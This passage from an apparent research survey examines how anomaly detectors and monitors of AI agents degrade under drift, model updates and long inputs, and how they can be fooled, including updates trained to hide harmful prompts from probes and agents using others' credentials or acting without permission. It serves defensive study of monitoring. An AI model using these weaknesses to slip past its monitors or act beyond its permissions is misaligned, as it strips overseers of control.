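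Part of this decline comes from malware authors, who rewrite their programs to escape detection. Han and colleagues' study is closer to legitimate drift, because it concerns detectors trained only on normal data. Their system, OWAD, uses a statistical test to compare the detector's scores from an old and a new period. If the scores differ, it picks out the few new records that best explain the difference, and an analyst checks them. OWAD then trains the detector on the records the analyst judged harmless, with a penalty for changing the parts of the model that matter most for behaviour that is still normal.

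They tried this on logs from a large Chinese power-grid company over 18 weeks, and reported false alarms for three representative devices:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original detector | Week 18, detector updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

Behaviour on device B changed gradually, as the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service changed greatly. Behaviour on device C changed suddenly, after a system update altered the order in which services started after a reboot. The new order was harmless, but it multiplied false alarms by 45.

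The updates reduced false alarms, but the company had no confirmed intrusions with which to test whether the updated detectors could still catch an intruder. Lane and Brodley found that side of the dilemma to be a serious problem. In a separate test on public logs with known anomalies, OWAD reduced both false alarms and misses. The drift test also has limits, since it found no shift on device A even in week 18, when false alarms had grown more than fivefold.

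### Why agents drift faster than people

Employees change their habits at different times, but agents that share a model can all change at once. If 10 of 1,000 employees change jobs in a given week, ten baselines go out of date. If the company replaces a model shared by 1,000 agents, all 1,000 baselines may be wrong within hours, before anyone knows what the new model normally does.

Agents' normal behaviour can change for innocent reasons. A new model may write one long script where the old one ran twenty short commands. New standing instructions can make every agent run the full test suite before each change. A new tool adds actions that appear in no baseline. Longer tasks involve more actions per run, which gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If ten agents start working in parallel under one account, together they will open files faster than any single agent did. One software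 release may bring several of these changes at once.

The claim that agents drift faster than people is an inference from how companies deploy agents. Direct evidence covers only some of these changes, mainly longer inputs and new model versions, and most of it comes from tests on prompts.

#### Longer inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on activation probes, which, like Raghav's classifiers, read a model's internal activations. The probes had to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were trained on short prompts and then tested on long ones, in which a request appeared among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

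One standard probe design missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A simpler probe, which averaged its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the long attacks because a short harmful passage hardly affects an average over so much text. Two probes that used the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks, but they flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1% to 2% of harmless short ones. Longer prompts caused more false alarms because the maximum score over many tokens is often high by chance.

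Training the probe on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times as much compute. A fix that needed less compute was to average the probe's scores over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average. Although trained only on short prompts, this probe missed only 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Monitors that read text can have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, missed 55% of the long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6%. The tests used user requests rather than agent actions, but an agent's trajectory also gets longer as its tasks do.

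#### New model versions

A probe depends on the internals of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four kinds of content, such as private data and harmful requests, and then modified the two models they monitored. Duan measured how often a probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, this rate fell by at least five percentage points in 43% to 54% of cases. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast, with a loss of 8 to 10 points on one small model after fine-tuning.

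A probe can pass this kind of test and still be useless at its threshold, because if every score rises equally, the ranking stays the same but far more of the harmless prompts exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the thresholds, and replaced the models with related public versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ranking hardly changed in any of these tests, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

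In that worst case, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40%. But each alarm was much weaker evidence of a harmful prompt, because the likelihood ratio had fallen from 39 to 5. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the same update raised the false-alarm rate about fivefold instead of 17-fold, which is consistent with the calculation that the rate rises by a larger factor at stricter thresholds.

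The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their former rate, but detection also fell, from 74% to 37%, so a team that watched only its alarm count would have taken the update for an improvement.

Nine of the ten rises came from tests that started with a base model. These tests usually replaced it with an instruction-tuned version, which is a bigger change than a typical upgrade. Of the eight updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, one more than doubled the false-alarm rate, the Mistral update cut it, and six left it within a factor of two. So an upgrade won't necessarily break a company's monitor, but the company can't tell without checking.

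### Remedies and what they cost

Organizations often know exactly when an agent's normal behaviour will change, because they schedule the change themselves. They lack this advantage with people. Han and colleagues recommend checking for drift after changes such as system updates. A company can also give the new version a small share of the work first and compare its behaviour with the old version's. Both are harder if an outside supplier updates the model without notice.

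Keeping a separate baseline for each task and model version stops one group's normal behaviour from looking unusual next to another's, but it leaves less data for each baseline. With 20 kinds of task and three model versions, the hypothetical fleet would need 60 baselines, each covering about 167,000 runs a month. By the rule of three, a month with no false alarms in one group would show only that its false-alarm rate was below about 2 in 100,000. A month with none across the whole fleet would put the limit at 3 in 10 million. A new model version also starts with no history, so there is no baseline when its behaviour is least familiar.

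An organization can fill that gap with *held-out clean data*. It stores harmless examples, runs them through the new model before release, and resets the threshold. In Shire and Kim's first group of nine tests, resetting the threshold with 1,000 stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target every time, with no new labelling. Duan's preferred repair, which maps the new model's activations back to the old one's, restored ranking in all 111 cases that needed it. But Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a mapping on the same nine tests, and the false-alarm rate stayed well off target in all nine with one version and in six with the other.

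The stored examples have to be clean. To flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold must sit near the tenth-highest score. If someone slips ten very high-scoring harmful prompts into the collection, they take the top ten places and the threshold rises to their level. When Shire and Kim did this, the reset probes flagged no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts. Here too the baseline absorbs harmful behaviour, but in a single step. Clean data also goes out of date, because last spring's tasks may be a poor guide to this autumn's. Agent runs are also harder to replay than prompts, because someone has to rebuild the files and systems that the agent worked on.

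A *drift alarm* warns that the baseline may be out of date. The most common kind tracks the detector's error rate, which requires knowing which of its classifications were correct. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this information usually arrives late for malware. It may never arrive for rogue agents that nobody catches.

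Comparing old and new scores requires no labels, but it can raise false alarms. In Shire and Kim's tests, a standard comparison of the two sets of scores cleared only 54% of the cases where the monitor's false-alarm rate was still acceptable. A check that estimated this rate from the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts cleared 90% of those cases and caught 92% of the cases where the rate was no longer acceptable. Neither method shows whether a change was legitimate. If a new model version makes all agents ignore the same restriction, the change will look like drift.

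So people have to examine some of the new behaviour, which is called *relabelling*. According to *Trident* (2026), the main remedy for drift in malware detection is to have experts label new samples periodically and then retrain. Pendlebury and colleagues found that retraining one detector every month on all the new apps, 71,988 over two years, raised its score from 0.58 to 0.82. Labelling only the 1% the detector was least certain about, 709 apps, raised it to 0.71, and labelling 10% raised it to 0.80. By one estimate they cite, an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that pace, 709 apps would take about nine days and the full set about 900 days.

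A little labelling helps a lot there, but one in ten of those apps was malicious. If one agent run in a million is rogue, 709 labelled runs will probably all be harmless, even if the detector is fairly good at choosing suspicious runs to label. The detector could learn from them which new behaviour to accept, but not what it should still catch.

An organization needs known bad examples that it can run again after every change. Shire and Kim trained model updates to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. In three of five attempts on one category, detection fell substantially, but neither the ranking check nor the false-alarm check flagged it. Testing on a small reserve of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, revealed the drop in all three. They designed this test after seeing the attack, and no attacker had tried to get around it. The equivalent for agents would be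 a library of staged rogue runs, which someone has to build, keep away from the agents and their training data, and extend whenever the agents get a new tool.

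## Field studies of anomaly detection in company networks

Researchers have published anomaly detectors since the 1980s, but most detectors that companies run look for known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why. By then, machine learning worked well for recommending products, filtering spam and reading printed text, but they argued that intrusion detection differs from those tasks in ways that a better algorithm alone would not fix.

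Mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, and a spelling checker can correct a letter that text-recognition software misreads. A spam filter can let some spam through to avoid losing real mail. In intrusion detection both kinds of error are serious, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster.

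Normal network traffic is more varied than people expect. Within one network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can vary widely from hour to hour, so harmless oddities turn up constantly. Detectors are also hard to test, because real traffic contains private messages and business secrets that few organizations will share. Many researchers therefore relied on artificial traffic from DARPA's 1998 and 1999 evaluations, which was badly out of date by 2010.

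Sommer and Paxson call the remaining problem the *semantic gap*. An anomaly detector can report that an accountant's computer sent ten times its usual amount of data last night, but the analyst wants to know whether that was theft or a backup. The answer depends on the organization's rules and plans, which are not in the detector's data. Some unusual activity is harmful, but training only on normal activity gives a detector no information about harm.

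Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful here, but they advised researchers to pick a narrow, well-understood threat and to be able to explain why their chosen features should reveal it. Later field studies offer only a rough test of this advice, because they differ in much more than how narrow they are.

### Planted insiders in a real company

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) uses the monitoring records of an entire company with about 5,500 employees, which researchers can rarely get. Software on the workstations logged about 5.5 million actions a day, including file access, emails, printing and web visits. An independent red team, playing the attacker, added malicious actions to the records of some real employees. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspire by email and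 chat to steal the company's intellectual property and found a rival firm. The researchers learned what the red team had planted only after producing their results.

They scored mostly *user-days*, each covering one employee's activity on one day. About one in 1,250 user-days (0.08%) contained planted activity, far above the hypothetical fleet's base rate of one in a million. The table shows how three of their detectors did on the September data, which had 98 planted user-days. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random planted user-day above a random ordinary one. The other columns count the planted user-days near the top of each detector's list.

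| Detector | AUC | In top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each day with the employee's other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Compares each day with everyone else's same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Looks for the leader of a group stealing files | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The first detector has easily the highest AUC. But an analyst who checked its top 500 user-days, about 17 a day, would find three planted ones and 497 false alarms. The month had over 100,000 user-days, so a planted user-day that outranks 97% of the rest can still have more than 3,000 ordinary ones above it. The third detector has the lowest AUC of the three but is by far the most useful to an analyst who can check only a limited number of alerts.

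That detector looked for a specific pattern of file access and chat contacts among people in leading positions. It excluded 33 of the 98 planted user-days because they didn't fit the pattern. Its success was also partly luck, because the team had built detectors for several types of insider and this type happened to resemble the red team's main scenario. Their detector for fraudsters had only one planted user-day in its top 1,000.

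Senator and colleagues found some evidence against relying on a few obvious signs. When they removed 29 features that hardly varied between user-days, the first detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. The features mattered in combination, even though each looked useless on its own.

Senator and colleagues ran the study on stored data, treated all the real employees as innocent, and tested only a couple of scenarios. They called the results encouraging but said the system was not yet ready for deployment.

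### Targeted phishing at a national laboratory

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) studied a much narrower problem, how to detect emails that trick employees of one organization into typing their passwords into a fake login page. They used 370 million emails collected over nearly four years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten such attacks. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms.

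Flagging unusual senders would have produced far too many alarms to be useful. An alarm for every new sender name that never became a regular correspondent would have gone off more than 1.1 million times. An alarm for every known name using a new address would have gone off 1.3 million times, because people have both private and work addresses and many people share a name.

To succeed, an attacker must get the victim to trust the sender and then visit a website that the attacker controls. The researchers therefore discarded every email in which nobody had clicked a link, which left about 2 million. For each click, the detector used two features of the website: how often anyone at the laboratory had visited it before, and how long before the email's arrival it was first visited. Two more features described the sender. When an attacker might be using a colleague's name, for example, the detector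 counted the earlier days on which that name had appeared with that address, and measured how regularly email was sent under that name.

The detector then ranked the clicks. Each click's score was the number of other clicks that it matched or exceeded in suspiciousness on *every* feature. If smaller values are more suspicious, the score of an event *E* is the number of other events *E*′ for which *E*ᵢ ≤ *E*′ᵢ for every feature *i*. A link to an unknown website therefore ranks low if it came from a familiar sender. Staff set a budget of ten alerts a day, and the detector kept the 300 top-ranked clicks of the past month, 30 for each daily alert. It raised an alarm when a new click was at least as suspicious as one of them.

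The new detector caught 17 of 19 known phishing campaigns, including two successful ones that the laboratory had missed until then, with a median of seven alarms a day. Three standard anomaly-detection methods, given the same features and alarm budget, caught three or four. The best of them would have needed 91 alarms a day to match the new detector. The standard methods raised alarms for clicks that were unusual but harmless, such as those of an employee who logged in from a distant city but had always lived there.

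Precision was still very low. At seven alarms a day, the 1,232-day test period would produce about 8,600 alarms, or roughly 500 for each campaign found. The laboratory could tolerate this because one analyst could check a month's alarms in under 15 minutes. The subject line, sender and link were enough to dismiss 98% of them in about two seconds each.

The detection rate of 17 out of 19 is probably an overestimate. The list of campaigns came from the laboratory's incident records and from 15,521 alarms that earlier versions of the same detector had raised, so it leaves out any attacks missing from both. One of the two missed attacks used a fake page hosted on Dropbox, a file-sharing service with a good reputation, over an encrypted connection that the laboratory didn't inspect. The detector did as well with three months of history as with six, but with only one month it missed another attack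 and its median rose to 18 alarms a day.

Narrow detectors can work elsewhere too. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) describes a detector for phishing sent from employees' hijacked accounts. The detector found hundreds of phishing emails, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails sent.

### Attackers moving between machines

An attacker who has taken over one laptop usually has to log in to other machines to reach anything valuable. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for such logins, built at Dropbox and tested on 784 million internal logins over 15 months. Flagging whatever was rare failed here too, because even after heavy filtering, an alarm for every new combination of machines and account would have gone off over 1,600 times a month. These alarms would have come from employees who were on call, back from holiday or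 using a server they seldom need.

The Hopper system links logins into paths and looks for paths on which a person switches to someone else's credentials and reaches a machine that this person has not used before. Employees doing ordinary work should rarely do both, but an attacker who needs more access than the first victim had can hardly avoid either.

When the logs clearly show a switch of credentials, Hopper treats these two conditions as a rule. But the logs are often ambiguous. If two administrators have logged in to the same server within the past day, either might have made the next login from it. Hopper ranks these ambiguous paths by how rare their steps are and raises an alarm only for the top few, with a budget of five alarms a day in the main test.

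Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks and raised an average of nine false alarms a day. An earlier anomaly detector would have raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks. The researchers had simulated 326 of the attacks and inserted them into the logs. The other was an exercise by Dropbox's own red team, which Hopper ranked as the most suspicious ambiguous path of its day. Dropbox knew of no real attack of this kind. Over 13 months of testing, Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms on the unaltered logs and detected only the red team's exercise.

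Half of the 18 misses came from faulty records, such as a server listed as a laptop. The other nine were stealthy simulated attacks that followed routes legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days. Allowing 11 alarms a day for ambiguous paths would have caught all nine.

### Why these two detectors raised so few alarms

Hopper raised few alarms mainly because filters had already removed 99.6% of all logins. Most of the removed logins were technical by-products of printing, software updates and similar activity, and gave nobody access to anything. Hopper falsely flagged 0.12% of the logins it examined, slightly worse than the 0.1% rate that produced 10,000 false alarms a month in the hypothetical fleet. Measured against all logins, its false-alarm rate was about 1 in 200,000, within the limit that Axelsson proposed. The phishing detector also examined only a small share of its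 data, about one email in 180.

Such filtering is safe because the question is narrow. Someone looking for stolen passwords can ignore an email whose links nobody clicked. A search for misuse in general can exclude very little, which was also true of Senator and colleagues' broader detectors.

Both systems also use features that follow from how the attack has to work. This raises the likelihood ratio, because attackers find such features hard to avoid and ordinary employees seldom combine them. The best evidence for this is the phishing detector's comparison with standard methods, which used the same features on the same data. Only the phishing detector's design specified which direction was suspicious for each feature and that an attack should look suspicious on all of them.

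Ranking events within an alarm budget lets staff choose roughly how many alarms they handle. A fixed threshold can produce any number of alarms, and setting it requires knowing in advance how suspicious an attack will look. But ranking can miss an attack if enough other events rank higher. Ho and colleagues warn that early emails from several successful phishing campaigns could push later ones out of the ranking, and they suggest raising the budget on such days.

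### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Most companies send their alarms to a security operations centre, a team that checks them around the clock or during working hours. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion-detection systems overwhelming.

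The 99% figure in the title comes from a single analyst, who told the interviewers that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Others have since treated it as a measurement. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of language-model agents for checking alerts, cites the study for false-positive rates "approaching 99%". Even taken literally, the remark means that 1% of alarms are real, which is a precision of 1%. It doesn't mean that the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, is 99%. One survey participant estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was real, and another estimated 50 in 200.

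Alahmadi and colleagues also found that many of these alarms were *benign triggers*, where the detector correctly identified the activity it was designed to detect, but the organization had a legitimate reason for it. Analysts distinguish these from false alarms, where nothing relevant happened. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name included "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Outdated versions of Java caused many other alarms, all accurate, at companies that had decided to keep using them.

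A more sensitive detector can't remove benign triggers, because it has no information about the business. Analysts often lack that information too. At one centre, they investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool. The networking team, who sat beside them, hadn't heard about it either. This was a simple case of baseline drift, and announcing the installation would have prevented the investigation.

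The study also describes alarm fatigue, in which constant false alarms wear analysts down until they stop trusting the tool. In its example, a newly installed detector at the US retailer Target found malware that was stealing customers' card data in 2013, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. By contrast, interviewed analysts who worked for outside customers tended to report anything doubtful, for fear of missing something and looking incompetent.

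This is good evidence about how analysts experience their work but weak evidence about how many attacks they miss. The study had few participants, mostly in the UK and mostly from security firms, and the researchers recruited them through existing contacts. An earlier interview study cited by Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a small field experiment in which 12 employees of a working security centre judged real alarms from that centre. They correctly decided whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but could seldom justify their decisions correctly. The 83% covers true and false alarms together, so accuracy on the true ones may be much lower. An organization that retrains a detector on its analysts'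 verdicts should expect some of those labels to be wrong.

### Language models that sort alerts

Language models could take over some of this checking, but the evidence so far comes mainly from benchmarks with the unrealistic base rates common in tests of agent detectors.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave four models two sets of alerts to classify as true or false, one with 50 true and 50 false, the other with five true and 30 false. GPT-5, now an old model, was the best of the four. It recognized nearly all the false alerts and also did well on the true ones. But the two sets contained only 80 false alerts in total, so by the rule of three, even a model with a perfect score on them could still mistake up to 3.75% of false alerts for true ones.

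That might be good enough to be useful. If 1% of a centre's alerts are real, a model that passed on all of those and 3.75% of the rest would reduce every 100 alerts to about five, one of them real. The more serious worry is that the model will close a real alert, since nobody may look at it again. The two sets contain only 55 true alerts, so even a model that caught them all could still miss up to about 5% of real alerts in general.

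These tests also involve less investigation than the real job. An analyst usually starts with a short alert and has to search the company's logs for an explanation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) builds a benchmark around that search. Five types of language-model agent each start from one alert and look for evidence in a working log-management system filled with recorded data. This is more realistic, but an agent working from recorded data still can't ask a colleague about recent changes.

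### From employees to agents

The detectors at Dropbox and the national laboratory depended on regularities in how people work, and Hopper also depended on filtering out automated activity. After the first round of filtering, 19.5 million logins remained at Dropbox, and about 30 routine automated connections accounted for more than 16 million of them. Hopper proposes a connection for removal if it occurs at least as often as an hourly job would, appears on at least half of all days and uses an account that belongs to no employee. The security team then approves the list.

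Hopper ignores connections that meet its conditions for routine automation, which was reasonable for programs that copied the same files every hour. An AI agent's connections could easily meet the same conditions, but the agent might use them for something quite different the next day. Hopper also ignores direct logins from any user or machine less than a week old. If a company gave its agents a new virtual machine for each task, their direct logins would always be exempt. Ho and colleagues studied only attackers who log in by hand and excluded malware that spreads by itself, so their detection rate doesn't show how well Hopper would catch an agent.

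Shared machines would also make logins harder to trace. Over 90% of the machines at Dropbox exchanged logins with at most ten others in either direction, which kept the number of possible paths manageable. If hundreds of agents work from the same server, almost any login from it could belong to any of them. Giving each agent its own account and recording which run started each login would remove most of this ambiguity.

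Hopper's signal, a switch of credentials that gains new access, applies to AI agents better than its filters do. An agent fits the signal if it finds an administrator's password and uses it to enter a server it couldn't otherwise reach, whether out of malice or to finish a task. But the signal doesn't cover an agent that deletes the wrong database using its own permissions. Ho and colleagues say that Hopper may miss attackers at organizations where many users have broad access, because those attackers don't need anyone else's credentials. It may miss agents with broad permissions for the same reason.

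Ranking within a budget would protect analysts from the flood of alarms that can follow a new model version, but it could also hide a drop in the detection rate. If thousands of harmless runs suddenly look strange, they take the top places, and a rogue run that would have ranked fifth last week may now rank five-hundredth. Analysts would still get about ten alarms a day, so the alarm count would not reveal the drop.

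A baseline that needs three months of history, as the phishing detector's did, may also be too slow for agents whose model changes every two months. But some of that detector's features would still be useful after a model change. For example, how often anyone in the organization has visited a website depends on the whole workforce, so replacing one agent's model hardly affects it. Such features should go out of date more slowly than a record of one agent's habits, unless agents come to make up most of the workforce.

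Staff at the national laboratory could dismiss most alarms in two seconds because the relevant facts fitted on one line. An alarm about an agent could make review easier by showing the agent's assigned task beside its action, context that the analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study often had to hunt for. Reviewing would probably still take longer than two seconds, since a strange command can be a sensible step in a long task. An agent can also make a chain of logins before an analyst has time to open the first alarm.

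## Controlled tests of detectors on AI agents

Dropbox knew of no real attack of the kind Hopper looks for, so nobody can say how many real attacks it would miss. In a controlled test, researchers stage the events and know which ones are harmful, so they can count both misses and false alarms. But they also choose the harmless events, which affects the scores.

### Agents and their twins

Canale and Soulis tested whether a company can find AI agents that employees run without approval. On one Windows laptop, they ran 12 imitation agents that left the same outward signs as real ones. Most contacted a language-model service every few seconds and sent harmless commands to a *shell*, the program that carries out typed commands. The requests used invalid keys, so no model directed the agents.

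They also ran nine harmless workloads. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a software package. Three were *behavioural twins*, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents, with the same shell and pattern of connections, but contacted a service with no language model, such as a public index of Python packages. The ninth was a script that an early version of their detector had wrongly flagged.

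The table shows which cases each detector flagged in most of five runs.

| Detector | Raises an alarm for | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | a program with the file name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | a script-running program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | any program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
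| Agent Detector | a program linked to a language model, often combined with a shell | 12 | 0 |

The signature detector found nothing because home-made scripts have no product name. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation, but missed an agent that used a model on the laptop and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The broad rule also flagged the laptop's code editor and Windows Explorer, which both start shells and hold web connections in normal use.

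No adjustment to these rules could have separated the agents from their twins. Canale and Soulis describe a program by its behaviour β (such as which processes it starts and when it connects) and its identity ι (the names of the software and of the services it contacts). An agent and its twin have the same β but a different ι. A detector that uses only β must therefore give both the same result, so it either misses the agent or flags the twin.

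Outside a test, ordinary scripts may rarely match an agent's behaviour exactly. Real agents could differ from them in ways that the two rules did not check, such as the delay between a model's reply and the agent's next command. Canale and Soulis leave richer behavioural detectors to future work.

Their own system, Agent Detector, checks the identity of the remote service against a catalogue of 184 entries for language-model services. It gets that identity from Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up service names, or from the fixed addresses that some providers publish. Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, similarly argue that in ordinary intrusion detection, detectors that learn only how programs, files and connections interact have trouble telling routine administration from an attack. Their system instead learns what is normal for each program name, file path or port.

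Canale and Soulis give three reasons why Agent Detector's perfect score overstates their system's performance. The system detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. They had corrected earlier versions after seeing the mistakes those versions made on the same test cases. And every scan took place within seconds of an agent's start, while Windows still had a record of the service name.

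The timing matters a great deal because the deployed version scans once an hour. In a separate experiment, agents kept a connection open to each of four providers without fixed addresses of their own. Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes, and this was done three times. It identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans. It never did so after 295 seconds, because the records had expired. It detected another agent, which connected only now and then, in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that ran inside a virtual Linux system, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

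Nine harmless cases are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. None of them raised an alarm, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 28%, since 0.72⁹ is roughly 0.05. A rate of 1% would easily fit this result, yet it would produce 80 false notices a day on 1,000 laptops scanned hourly for eight hours. The 28% limit also assumes that the nine cases are a random sample of what employees do, but Canale and Soulis picked them by hand.

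Identity helps find agents, but it does not show whether an approved agent is misbehaving. A coding agent contacts the same provider through the same software whether it is fixing a bug or deleting the wrong database.

### Failed runs and rules that read nothing

A monitor has to look at an agent's run to judge its conduct. But a detector can score well in a controlled test by picking up side effects of how the researchers built the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examines this problem in agents that fail at their tasks without any error message. In the title, "baseline" means a simple rule that a detector should beat, not a stored record of normal behaviour.

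These rules don't use the content of the agent's actions. They predict whether a run failed from the length of its transcript or the number of steps, and they place the error at a fixed position, which is the first, middle or last step depending on the rule.

The main data come from tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The final state of the database shows whether an agent completed the task. In these data, the agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, and succeeded in 64 of 660 runs.

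The study's own detector compares the model's internal activations just before each action with those from successful runs. For step *t*, the distance is

*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − μ)/σ‖ ÷ √*d*

where *h*ₜ is the list of *d* activations, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the successful runs. So *z*ₜ is roughly how many standard deviations a typical activation lies from its usual value. The run's score is its largest *z*ₜ.

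The table gives each method's AUC for ranking failed runs above successful ones. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 |
| Unusual order of tools | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 |

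Counting steps did better than every method except the one based on activations, and the 95% intervals for these two methods overlap. The language model classified 99% of runs as failures. It was given only the transcript, and an agent can end with an equally polite message whether it finished the job or changed nothing in the database.

Run length, however, does not reliably predict failure. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, and length alone had an AUC of 0.740. Failed shop runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the AUC fell to 0.456, so a detector trained on the airline runs to flag long runs would have done worse than chance on the shop runs.

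The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. In a smaller set of runs, GPT-4o played the customer and the text method scored 0.805. With an open model as the customer and the same agent and settings, it scored 0.547. The activation method scored 0.781 and 0.810, respectively. A company whose agents talk to real customers, or to other companies' agents, could see a similar change without altering its own system.

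The study also tested a mild form of drift by making the agent's choice of words more random. With the old reference runs, the activation method's AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and new reference runs raised it to 0.814. In another test, AUC stayed above 0.8 with as few as five successful reference runs. So a company could rebuild the reference soon after a model update, but it would need far more runs to set a threshold with a low false-alarm rate.

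An analyst who receives an alarm about a run of several hundred steps also wants to know where to look. On the shop tasks, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, while the activation method was right only 12% of the time. This gap reflects the labels more than the methods, because when an agent gave up, the labelling rule marked the point where it did so, usually the end. Only 66 of 596 failures had an identifiable action after which the agent could no longer complete the task. On failures of that kind, the best fixed-position rule did about as well as guessing.

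Two other collections of runs are better tests of locating errors because their labels are spread throughout the run. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In its larger part, always naming the first step was right 16% of the time and the best published method was right 52% of the time, so that method evidently uses information from the run. TRAIL contains 143 real runs, typically more than 30 steps long. GPT-4o never named exactly the right step, and it came within two steps in 18% of runs. Most TRAIL runs contain several errors, so which step counts as right is partly a matter of choice.

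These are all failures to do a job, and an over-eager agent is more likely to do too much than to give up. But the same flaw could easily affect a test of rogue agents. If every staged rogue run is longer than the harmless runs, or uses a tool that none of them use, a detector can score well without detecting any unauthorized action. Testers can check for this by scoring a rule that uses only the length of the run.

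### The same action with and without permission

A more direct way to remove such clues is to stage the same task twice and change only whether the agent has permission. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) did this with 24 task templates, including exporting data and granting access. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket, and that fact makes a critical action allowed in one and forbidden in the other. The action can look identical in both, much like an agent and its behavioural twin.

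The researchers ran four open models with mock tools and compared three monitors. The first applies a simple formula to the model's internal activations. The second is a text classifier trained on everything the agent has read and written. The third is a language model that reads the history and the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. The table gives the AUC of each monitor.

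| Moment and comparison | Activations | Text classifier | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Just before the action, against all permitted actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Just before the action, against the same action with permission | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

All three monitors are barely better than guessing until the agent has written its plan. After that, all three are good, and monitors that read text do slightly better when the only question is whether the action is permitted. That makes sense, because the text contains the fact that answers it. A monitor that can delay an action until it has read the reasoning therefore has much better evidence than one that has to predict trouble early.

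Fayyazi and colleagues set the activation monitor's threshold to flag 10% of permitted critical actions. In new tests, it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of permitted critical actions. A chain-of-thought monitor with the same false-alarm rate prevented about as many violations, but it processed about 4,000 tokens per action and took 33 seconds per call, while the activation monitor took less than a tenth of a second.

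According to Fayyazi and colleagues, the activation monitor detects the agent's own belief that an action is unauthorized. In one test, the agents took planted instructions signed in the user's name as genuine, and the monitor did not react until the researchers recalibrated it on 29 tasks. The monitor could also miss an agent that goes rogue because it wrongly believes it has permission. That agent's written reasoning might look innocent too, so a monitor would need to check the permission against a record that the agent did not write.

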